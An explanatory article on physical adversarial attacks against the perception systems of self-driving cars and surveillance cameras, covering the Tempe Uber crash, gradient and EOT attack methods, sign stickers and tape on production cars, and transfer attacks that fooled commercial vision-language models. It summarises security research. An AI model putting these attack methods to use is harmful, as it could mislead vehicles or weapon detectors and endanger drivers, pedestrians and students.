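# Deliberately fooling autonomous vehicles and surveillance cameras: how machines are made to misidentify objects, and how the risk is weighed

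## How does a machine's label for an object turn into an action?

Autonomous vehicles and many surveillance systems act on the labels that software gives to parts of a camera image. A car brakes when its software labels something a pedestrian or a stop sign, and a guard gets an alert when a surveillance system labels something a gun. The sensors and software that label objects and work out their positions are called a perception system. These systems make mistakes on their own, but people can also cause mistakes on purpose by designing an object, a print or a pattern of light that gets the wrong label. How much harm a wrong label does depends on the steps between the label and the action.

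Two kinds of program produce the labels. A classifier gives a whole image one label, along with a score for every possible label, such as 0.92 for "stop sign" and 0.05 for "speed limit". A detector finds objects within an image and gives each a box, a label and a score. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the label is correct nine times in ten, even though the score looks like a probability.

### From sensor to brake

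An autonomous car senses its surroundings with cameras and often radar, lidar (laser ranging) and short-range ultrasonic sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes how software first cleans and synchronises the recordings. If the car has several sensors, the software may combine their data into one estimate of the scene, which is called sensor fusion. Detectors then label the objects in the scene.

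A detector that works frame by frame can box an object in one frame and miss it in the next. Tracking software smooths out these gaps. It links detections across frames, estimates speed and heading from the changes in position, and keeps tracking an object for a short while when the detector misses it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical limit at under three seconds.

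The software next predicts each object's path in the near future. The label matters a great deal here because vehicles mostly follow lanes and people on foot may not. A planner then picks a path and speed for the car that avoid the predicted paths and obey the signs, and a controller converts the plan into braking, acceleration and steering. The process repeats as new sensor data arrive. With driver assistance, a human driver must supervise all of this, while an automated driving system drives without supervision within set limits.

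### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

A modified Volvo operated by Uber struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Uber was using the car to test an automated driving system, with a human operator on board as a backup. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, obtained the car's logs. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists every label the software gave the woman.

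Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, with the car travelling at 44 mph, or about 20 metres a second. The sensors found her in reasonable time, and the problem was predicting her path. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal based on its label. It generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

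| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Standing still, not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
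| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The right-hand column never shows her real path, which was sideways across the lanes. Her changing position was the evidence that she was crossing, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it gave her a new label. A continual "pedestrian" label could have helped, because the software could then have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

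The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the design permitted. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, during which the system held back the brakes while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. When the pause ended, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and the design ruled out braking hard only to soften a crash. The system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

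The misclassification was unintended, since nobody had dressed the woman or painted the bicycle to confuse a sensor. It was not the only failure. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a personal phone, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber's safety culture. Whenever Uber's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

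Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and re-ran the crash data on the newer version. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the newer version correctly labelled the pedestrian from about 88 metres away and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also contained other changes, so the re-run doesn't isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

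### From camera to police

In a surveillance system, people usually carry out the last steps. Some systems flag a person or vehicle in a closed area after hours. Others detect particular objects. Gun detection in American schools is a good example because vendors and schools have published the steps.

Detection software can recognise an object only if the camera captures it clearly enough. ZeroEyes, a company that sells gun detection, states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its software does not detect concealed or holstered weapons, and that as a rule of thumb a gun must fill at least 0.1% of the pixels in the frame, which is a patch about 45 pixels square in an ordinary high-definition image. When the detector scores something high enough as a "gun", the software sends an alert. At ZeroEyes, an operator sees the image with a green box around the suspected weapon, enlarges it, and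 either presses "dispatch" or marks a false alarm. Pressing "dispatch" notifies school staff, the school's police officer, the emergency call centre and local police, in as little as three to five seconds according to the company.

Baltimore County in Maryland uses a rival product, Omnilert, on more than 7,000 school cameras, and its own safety staff review the alerts. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), reviewers validate or cancel each alert, and only validated alerts go to the police. Other administrators also receive the notifications for information.

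### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A detector's raw output includes many low-scoring boxes, most of them around nothing of interest. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software ignores a box. Suppose that a pistol half covered by a sleeve scores 0.55 and a black phone in another student's hand scores 0.60. With the threshold at 0.7, the software ignores both, and the pistol is a false negative (a missed threat). At 0.5, both set off an alert, and the phone is a false positive (a false alarm). Because the phone scores higher, any threshold low enough to flag the pistol also flags the phone. Adjusting the threshold to reduce one kind of error therefore usually increases the other. To reduce both, engineers need a better detector or a better picture, so that the pistol scores higher than the phone.

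The choice is harder when there are many cameras. If each of Baltimore County's 7,000 cameras produced one false alarm a year (a rate invented for illustration), reviewers would get about 19 a day. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) reports that alerts for non-weapons are "not uncommon" and that a person needs to check every alert. Walk-through detectors involve the same trade-off, since the chance of finding a small knife depends on the sensitivity setting.

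ZeroEyes says it prioritizes detecting guns over reducing false positives, because its analysts filter the false positives out. That is a sensible use of reviewers, but they can only correct alerts that reach them, and a gun that scores below the threshold doesn't trigger an alert.

A car in traffic has no time for a human to review what it detects, so a false positive can make it brake hard for nothing. Uber's one-second pause in Tempe was meant to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, and the company accepted that it would also delay the response to real emergencies. Uber later told the NTSB that removing the pause, along with its other changes, had not increased false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

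### Errors that someone designs

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to spam filters in 2004 and the modern methods for images to two groups working independently in 2013. The change to the image is often too small for a person to notice. A physical adversarial example is a real object, print or light that affects the model through a sensor. Two of the first were printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else, and a toy turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. An adversarial patch is an adversarial example in the form of a printed pattern that covers only part of a scene or object.

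Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, sorted attacks on detectors by their effect. A hiding attack causes a false negative, meaning the system misses an object that is there. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can keep the detector from reporting the sign. An appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there. Gupta and Passerone cite one in which an electronic display shows the image of a pedestrian and the car makes an emergency stop.

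Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the internal workings of the target model. Someone who has downloaded an open detector, for instance, can compute how changing each pixel would change the score. NIST says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit images and read the answers, as a customer of an online image-labelling service does. Outsiders attacking commercial cars are usually in this position, because the makers keep their software closed. Attackers commonly get around this through transfer, which is when an adversarial example works against a model other than the one it was designed on. For example, an attacker builds a sticker against a public sign-recognition model and hopes that it also works on the car.

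### One wrong image, one whole encounter

Researchers measure how well an attack works with the attack success rate, the share of trials in which it has its intended effect. That rate depends on what counts as a trial, which may be a single image or a car's whole approach to a sign.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both how often attacks hid stop signs from a detector and whether they made a car run the sign. They filmed printed attack signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, recorded how often four detectors found them, and fed those detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack succeeded 71% of the time when counted per image, but no attack made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Just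 before that point, with one typical attack, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames, and the tracker had already registered it. The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect, because the same detector missed an untouched sign in every frame beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, its miss rate with no attack is about 66%.

When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and the sign's apparent size as the car approaches, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points, so the earlier result does not prove safety.

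Memory can also help the attacker. In later tests on commercial cars, the same group found that once the software has detected a sign, it commonly remembers it until the car has passed. A hiding attack must then succeed at every moment when detection is possible, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If there were ten such moments and they were independent, which real video frames are not, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed in about 35% of encounters. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time would succeed in about 65%.

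A system can also do something dangerous when the label is no longer the problem. In Tempe, the software correctly computed 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was coming, but its design held back the brakes. In October 2025, police went to a Baltimore County high school over a gun alert that the district's reviewers had cancelled more than ten minutes earlier.

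## How can a harmless object be made to look like something else to a machine?

Attackers find adversarial examples with much the same calculation that engineers use to train image software. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern classifiers and detectors, turns pixel values into a score for each label through many layers of addition and multiplication by numbers called weights. During training, software measures the error in the scores and calculates how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower it. The results for all the weights make up the gradient, which the software uses to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient for the pixels instead, to find which to brighten and which to darken so that the wrong label's score rises fastest.

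Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, one of the two groups that discovered the effect in images, found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change could make a network mislabel a picture. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Their search for such changes was slow, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reduced it to a single step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their method computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Later methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one, while keeping every pixel close to its original value.

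### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier with only one layer. In this example, the input is a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It labels the picture "rifle" if the total is above zero and "turtle" if it is below zero.

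Suppose a photograph of a turtle scores −1. The attacker adds 0.02 to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel raises the total by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 10,000 pixels raise it by 2.0. The score is now +1, and the classifier labels the photograph "rifle". If it converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, the probability of "rifle" has risen from 27% to 73%. No pixel has changed by more than about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so the change is hard to see.

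The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker had moved each pixel up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have shifted by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. Ordinary camera noise is random in this way, so it rarely changes a label.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule. If an image has n pixels, the weights have an average size of m, and every pixel changes by ε in the worst direction, the score changes by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this on a one-layer classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The changes were a quarter of the brightness range, much larger than in the example above, but people could still read the digits.

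### Why early examples failed in print

Someone who alters an object can't control every pixel that reaches the model, as they could with an image file, because a camera captures the object first. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) describe a 2016 team that photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and still fooled a classifier. But the phone faced the page almost squarely, and software used printed markers to warp and crop each photograph back to the original shape. Other researchers found that the effect often vanished after minor changes to the image, such as a different viewing angle.

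In the worked example, if the camera moves slightly, a dot brightened for a pixel with a positive weight may land on one with a negative weight. Once enough dots have moved, the changes match the weights only by chance, and most of the gain of 2.0 disappears. Distance also reduces the gain, because neighbouring dots blur into one pixel and their opposite changes cancel out. A shadow can alter brightness by far more than 0.02. Camera noise and inaccurate printer colours cause further errors.

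### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues built these disturbances into the search itself. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one pattern that works well on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

- $x$ is the original image or surface pattern, and $x'$ is the altered version that the attacker is looking for.
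- $t$ is one way in which a camera might record it, with a particular angle, distance, lighting and noise. $t(x')$ is the resulting picture.
- $T$ is the whole range of views that the attacker prepares for, and $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over views drawn at random from it.
- $y^{*}$ is the label that the attacker wants, and $P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives it for that picture.
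- $d$ measures how different the altered and original versions look in the same view, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts against the pattern.

Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities favours patterns that work from every view. A pattern that gets a probability of 0.5 in each of two views has the same plain average, 0.5, as one that gets 0.99 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The average logarithm is −0.69 for the steady pattern and −2.31 for the uneven one, so the search ranks the steady one higher.

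The program can't average over every possible view, so it picks a few at random, averages their gradients, adjusts the pattern and repeats the process with new views. For a solid object, 3D graphics software generates the views. Once the angle and lighting are fixed, each pixel in the rendered picture is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the program can trace the gradient from the picture back to those colors.

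The attacker generally has to make larger changes to the pattern for it to work across a wider range of views, and EOT does not guarantee that it will work outside that range.

### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and the other three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested EOT on Inception-v3, a freely available classifier. It chooses one of 1,000 labels for a whole picture and gets 78% of standard test photographs right. The attack was white-box, and the team chose at random which wrong labels to aim for.

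The researchers began with simulations. They tested 1,000 flat images, each viewed in 1,000 random ways, and the classifier gave the chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average. They then designed 200 surface patterns for ten digital 3D objects, including a sofa, a taxi and a teddy bear. These patterns produced the chosen wrong label 83.4% of the time on average, though some worked far less often than others.

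For the physical test, the team added camera noise, varied lighting and printer colour errors to the simulated views, and printed two objects on a commercial colour 3D printer. They took 100 photographs of each object, walking around it and varying the height. Copies with normal colouring got the correct label every time.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Got that label | Got another wrong label | Got the correct label |
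|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were related to the chosen one. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", and the baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery". The pattern evidently made a group of related labels more likely.

*Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, the announcement from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), said both objects fooled the network "no matter what angle" it views them from. That overstates the result, particularly for the baseball, which missed its chosen label in 41 of 100 photographs. The rates are also per photograph, and the team did not measure how a system that follows an object through a video would classify it.

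The experiment showed that a solid object can keep its false label from most angles under ordinary light, which earlier failures had put in doubt. It did not test the turtle on any deployed security or driving system, such as a gun detector, an airport scanner or a car. Inception-v3 also had to assign one of its labels, whereas a detector can report nothing. The opposite and more dangerous case, a weapon that passes as something harmless, remained a suggestion. MIT CSAIL mentioned a bomb that software would classify as a tomato, but added that such a disguise would be extremely difficult, partly because airports use X-rays.

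### From labels to boxes

Repainting a whole object is often impractical, so an attacker may instead use an adversarial patch, which covers a small area but can change its appearance by any amount. A person can see the patch but may take it for a sticker or a piece of art. Another team used EOT to design a patch, averaging over backgrounds and positions as well as views so that it works in many different scenes.

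To fool a classifier, an attacker only has to raise one label above the rest. A detector instead scores many overlapping candidate boxes, several of which may fit the same object. A hiding attack has to push all of those boxes below the detection threshold, while an appearing attack needs only one box above it. In both cases the attacker can still use EOT, replacing the label's probability with the relevant box scores. The patch doesn't have to cover the object, because a detector computes each box's score from a fairly wide area of the image.

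*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested patches on three types of detector, using only the scores the detectors returned and not their internal workings. The patches suppressed detections strongly in the two older types and substantially in the third, which uses the transformer design common in recent AI models. In a small trial with printed patches, one changed a detector's top label from "bicycle", with a score of 0.95, to "motorbike", with a score of 0.36. This counts as a false label only if the software accepts scores that low. With a threshold of 0.5, it would ignore the motorbike too, and the patch would in effect have hidden the bicycle. Researchers have used similar methods on road signs and on patches that people wear.

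### Why do such examples exist?

Researchers still disagree about the basic mechanism (Gorton and Lewis, 2025, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*). The two most influential accounts are largely compatible.

The first explanation comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued that deep networks are too close to linear because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of error scattered between the training pictures. If Goodfellow's group is right, the sum in the worked example also applies to deep networks, at least approximately.

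Their main evidence was the success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear. It made one deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. If their account is right, different networks should also make the same mistakes. When the deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a deliberately non-linear classifier, the figure was only 54.3%. The non-linear classifier was also much less confident when fooled, though its design made it poorly suited to general use.

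The strict version of this account has not held up. A common type of network is made of many flat pieces joined at bends, and the strict version requires an image and its adversarial twin to lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, with more bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The looser version still holds, because many small changes can add up even on a bent surface if the slope keeps roughly the same direction.

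The linear account explains how small changes gain so much influence, but not why a network learns to respond to them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks do so because faint patterns in photographs help to predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change allowed. Training rewards only usefulness, so a network picks up useful but fragile features that people do not notice, and an attacker can flip them without altering anything a person would look at.

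Researchers tested whether the faint alterations that fool a network carry real information about what is in a photograph. They gave each training photograph a random label and altered it slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. To a person, the result might be a dog marked "cat". They then trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harsher version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes were consistently paired with the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right. It can only have learned this from the faint alterations, so they must carry real information about what is in a photograph.

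This is strong evidence that fragile features exist and that networks use them. It does not show that they cause every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' scores. An attack that did so had probably altered features that all the networks use, while one that didn't had exploited a quirk of the original. When each pixel could change by at most three brightness steps, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the copies. At eight steps, that share fell to 0.2%.

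Crawford and colleagues applied slight rotations, crops and colour shifts to their altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label about 95% of the time, while examples designed not to affect the copies returned to the correct label in about 86% of cases. An alteration printed on a real object has to keep working through changes like these, so physical attacks probably rely mostly on features that many networks share. People can sometimes recognise such features too. When *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations that several networks produced for the same picture, recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog.

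More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store information. A network may have only a few hundred internal numbers to represent thousands of features. This works because most features are absent from any one picture, but because features share numbers, activating one also activates others slightly. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. An attacker can weakly activate many irrelevant features whose side effects all push the network towards the wrong label, as in the worked example but with features in place of pixels.

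Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small artificial networks in which they could calculate the best possible attack from the overlaps between features. A gradient search found nearly identical attacks. As the overlaps in separate networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. The researchers conclude that overlap is enough to cause the problem but is not the only possible cause. The evidence from realistic networks is more limited. Gorton and Lewis found indirect signs that image networks trained to resist attacks have less overlap, but they could not reduce the overlap directly to test whether this increased resistance.

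### Are current models still vulnerable?

The early experiments used older classifiers, but today's largest image models are also vulnerable. These are vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene, such as a market. They designed the changes on three small public models and never queried the target models, so the attack relied on the changes transferring from one model to another. It succeeded for an average of 77% of images across ten commercial models, with rates of 77% on GPT-5.4, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 81% on Gemini 3.1. An image counted as a success if a language model rated the description's similarity to the false scene above a set threshold.

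Attacks have improved quickly. A method from 2025 that used the same three public models succeeded on only 36% of images against the same ten targets. The new alterations were faint but about three times as large per pixel as in the worked example. When Nie and colleagues halved the limit on their size, the average success rate against six of the commercial models fell from 81% to 48%. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably protect it. Against GPT-5.5, the success rate was 64% without reasoning and 70% with a high level of reasoning.

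In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) separately reported similar results. Their attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded up to 97% of the time when the researchers could query the target while preparing the attack, and up to 93% when they could not.

Some newer models appear harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compared small commercial models from two generations by asking them whether an altered picture matched an altered caption. One attack succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini and nano, but 47% on GPT-5 mini and 33% on GPT-5 nano. Vulnerability also varies between models of similar age. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision, a freely downloadable model, lost at most 10.4 percentage points of accuracy under attack. Its rival LLaVA lost more,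 but was more accurate to begin with.

All these tests on vision-language models used altered image files, with no printing and no camera. Anyone who can upload a picture to such a model can attack it this way. To fool a model that receives its images from a camera, an attacker still needs a pattern that works despite changes in angle, distance and light, and EOT remains a standard tool for making one. *Tex3D* (2026) applies EOT to the surfaces of objects to mislead models that control a robot using camera images and spoken or written instructions.

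## Can altered road signs mislead the cars people drive?

Altered signs have misled a few production cars. Most attempts to hide a real sign from such cars have failed, but attempts to make them detect a false sign have worked much better. Wang and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offer sign reading. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a detector picks out signs, and the dashboard shows them to the driver. In some cars, the reading can also change the car's speed.

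### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it a 45 mph speed limit sign. The stickers looked like graffiti or abstract art, which drivers are used to seeing on signs. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves on 17 common American signs and did not test a car's own software. The attack was therefore white-box, meaning they knew the classifier's inner workings.

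They photographed the sign from 15 fixed positions, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier gave the false label every time. In four photographs that label scored below 0.5, so software with a threshold at that level would have ignored it. The team then filmed the sign with a phone in a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the false label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second classifier, trained mainly on German signs, classified the stop sign as an 80 km/h speed limit in 87.5% of frames from a similar drive.

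Neither classifier had to find the sign, because the researchers cropped every image around it by hand. When they cropped the images at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the first classifier gave a wrong label in 90% of images, including 70% with the label the researchers had chosen. A car has to find the sign in a whole street scene, which requires a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), an early reply, made this objection. Within months, Eykholt's group adapted the method to fool a detector.

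Ordinary models remain vulnerable to the original method. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied it to a real 35 mph sign and photographed the altered sign from less than five metres away. Four standard classifiers identified it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and versions trained to resist such attacks did so in 12. Detectors can also fail in a moving vehicle. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 metres away, and the pattern fooled its detector at 25 and 20 metres. A second model, which outlines objects instead of drawing boxes around them, still found the sign in the same camera's images.

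### Tape on a speed limit

*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests on two production cars, a Tesla Model S and a Model X from 2016, which read signs with a camera system made by the supplier Mobileye. The researchers designed stickers to fool a classifier of their own and put them on a 35 mph sign, which the Teslas' camera read as 85 mph. They then removed stickers to see how few were needed, and found that one short strip of black tape on the "3" was enough. In a driving test, the cruise control began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed.

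The tape is an adversarial example in the sense that someone designed it to cause a wrong reading, though placing it didn't require computing a gradient. It presumably made the 3 look more like an 8. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Mobileye replied that a person could have misread the sign too. McAfee reported that many people who saw the sign did not notice any alteration.

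The acceleration depended on an early version of Tesla's cruise control, which the driver engaged by double-tapping a lever. Fortune (2020) noted that the driver still had to pay attention. Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. A 2020 car with Mobileye's newer camera did not misread the sign, though McAfee called its testing of that car very limited. Tesla's newest cars at the time did not appear to read speed limits. That has since changed, and Wang and colleagues include Tesla in their list of 13 brands.

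### Thirty combinations on four cars

By 2024, two academic teams had also tried their attacks on production cars, but each used only one car model and made one attempt per test. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether published attacks work on popular cars in general. They chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between AI models in physical tests. These came from Eykholt's group, Zhao and colleagues, and a 2022 study by Jia and colleagues that had fooled a single unnamed production car. None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. Against the original target AI models, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals and the third did better.

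The group borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. It agreed with the makers not to identify them, and instead lists the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, one of which is a decoy. One of the four cars read only stop signs, two read only speed limits, and one read both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. The group designed every attack against two public detectors in turn and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. With three attacks and two detectors, this gave 30 combinations, and the group ran each one three times.

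In each run, the car drove towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the empty roof of a parking structure on a sunny afternoon. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit as it passed the sign, since these cars show a new limit only once it applies. The attack success rate is therefore measured per encounter. The cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

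| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Does the car keep a sign in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Two combinations hid the sign in all three runs and the other 28 never did, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models, though they generally counted success per image.

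Results on public models did not reliably predict results on cars. Both successful attacks were on the same car's recognition of stop signs. They used the methods of Eykholt's group and of Zhao and colleagues, whose original transfer rates were only 18.9% and 46.1%. Each method fooled that car with a pattern designed against one of the two public detectors, but not with a pattern designed against the other. The method of Jia and colleagues had the highest original transfer rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the cars. Wang's group reported the successful attacks to the manufacturer. The group could not determine why this one car was so easy to fool, but suggests that the maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or may still be using an older design.

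Three runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one case out of eight. The group says the sunlight would have changed during a much longer series of runs. It tested only in bright daylight and only with attacks designed on other models, so an attacker who had extracted a car's own software might do better. The group also estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, one of which the group did not test, and treats one car model as representative of its whole brand.

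### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars they tested keep a sign in memory for much longer than ordinary tracking software would. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign, displaying the speed limit as they passed the spot or keeping the stop sign on the dashboard until then. The fourth had dropped the sign within 20 seconds.

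Because of this memory, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments hides a sign in only 35% of encounters, while one that succeeds 10% of the time at each makes a false sign appear in 65%. Real moments are not independent, because the print, the light and the camera barely change during one approach. If an attack worked either at all ten moments or at none, the two figures would be 90% and 10%. The true values probably lie between these extremes, so memory helps appearing attacks less than the simple calculation suggests.

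Wang and colleagues describe memory as one potential major reason why the hiding attacks failed so often. It cannot be the only reason, because in their tests Car 1 resisted all six combinations without a long memory, and the car they did fool had a long memory. The patterns may have transferred badly to most of the cars' detectors.

### Earlier results, recounted per encounter

To see how much memory would change published results, the group devised two measures that turn success per frame into estimated success per encounter. SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

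$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,m/n} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i)^{m/n} \qquad m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

- $d$ is the distance from which the detector can normally find the sign, divided into $n$ equal stretches.
- $h_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ in which the hiding attack works, and $a_i$ is the same for the appearing attack.
- $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is how long the car must detect a sign before it enters memory.
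- $m$ is therefore the number of chances that the car has to memorise the sign.

An attack that works in every frame of the nearer half of the approach and in none of the farther half has an average success rate of 50% per frame. On the new measure, it scores 0% if it hides a sign, because the car memorises the sign early, and 100% if it makes a fake sign appear. When both kinds of attack work equally often in each stretch, the appearing attack never scores lower than the hiding attack. For example, with five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding succeeds in 3% of encounters and appearing in 97%.

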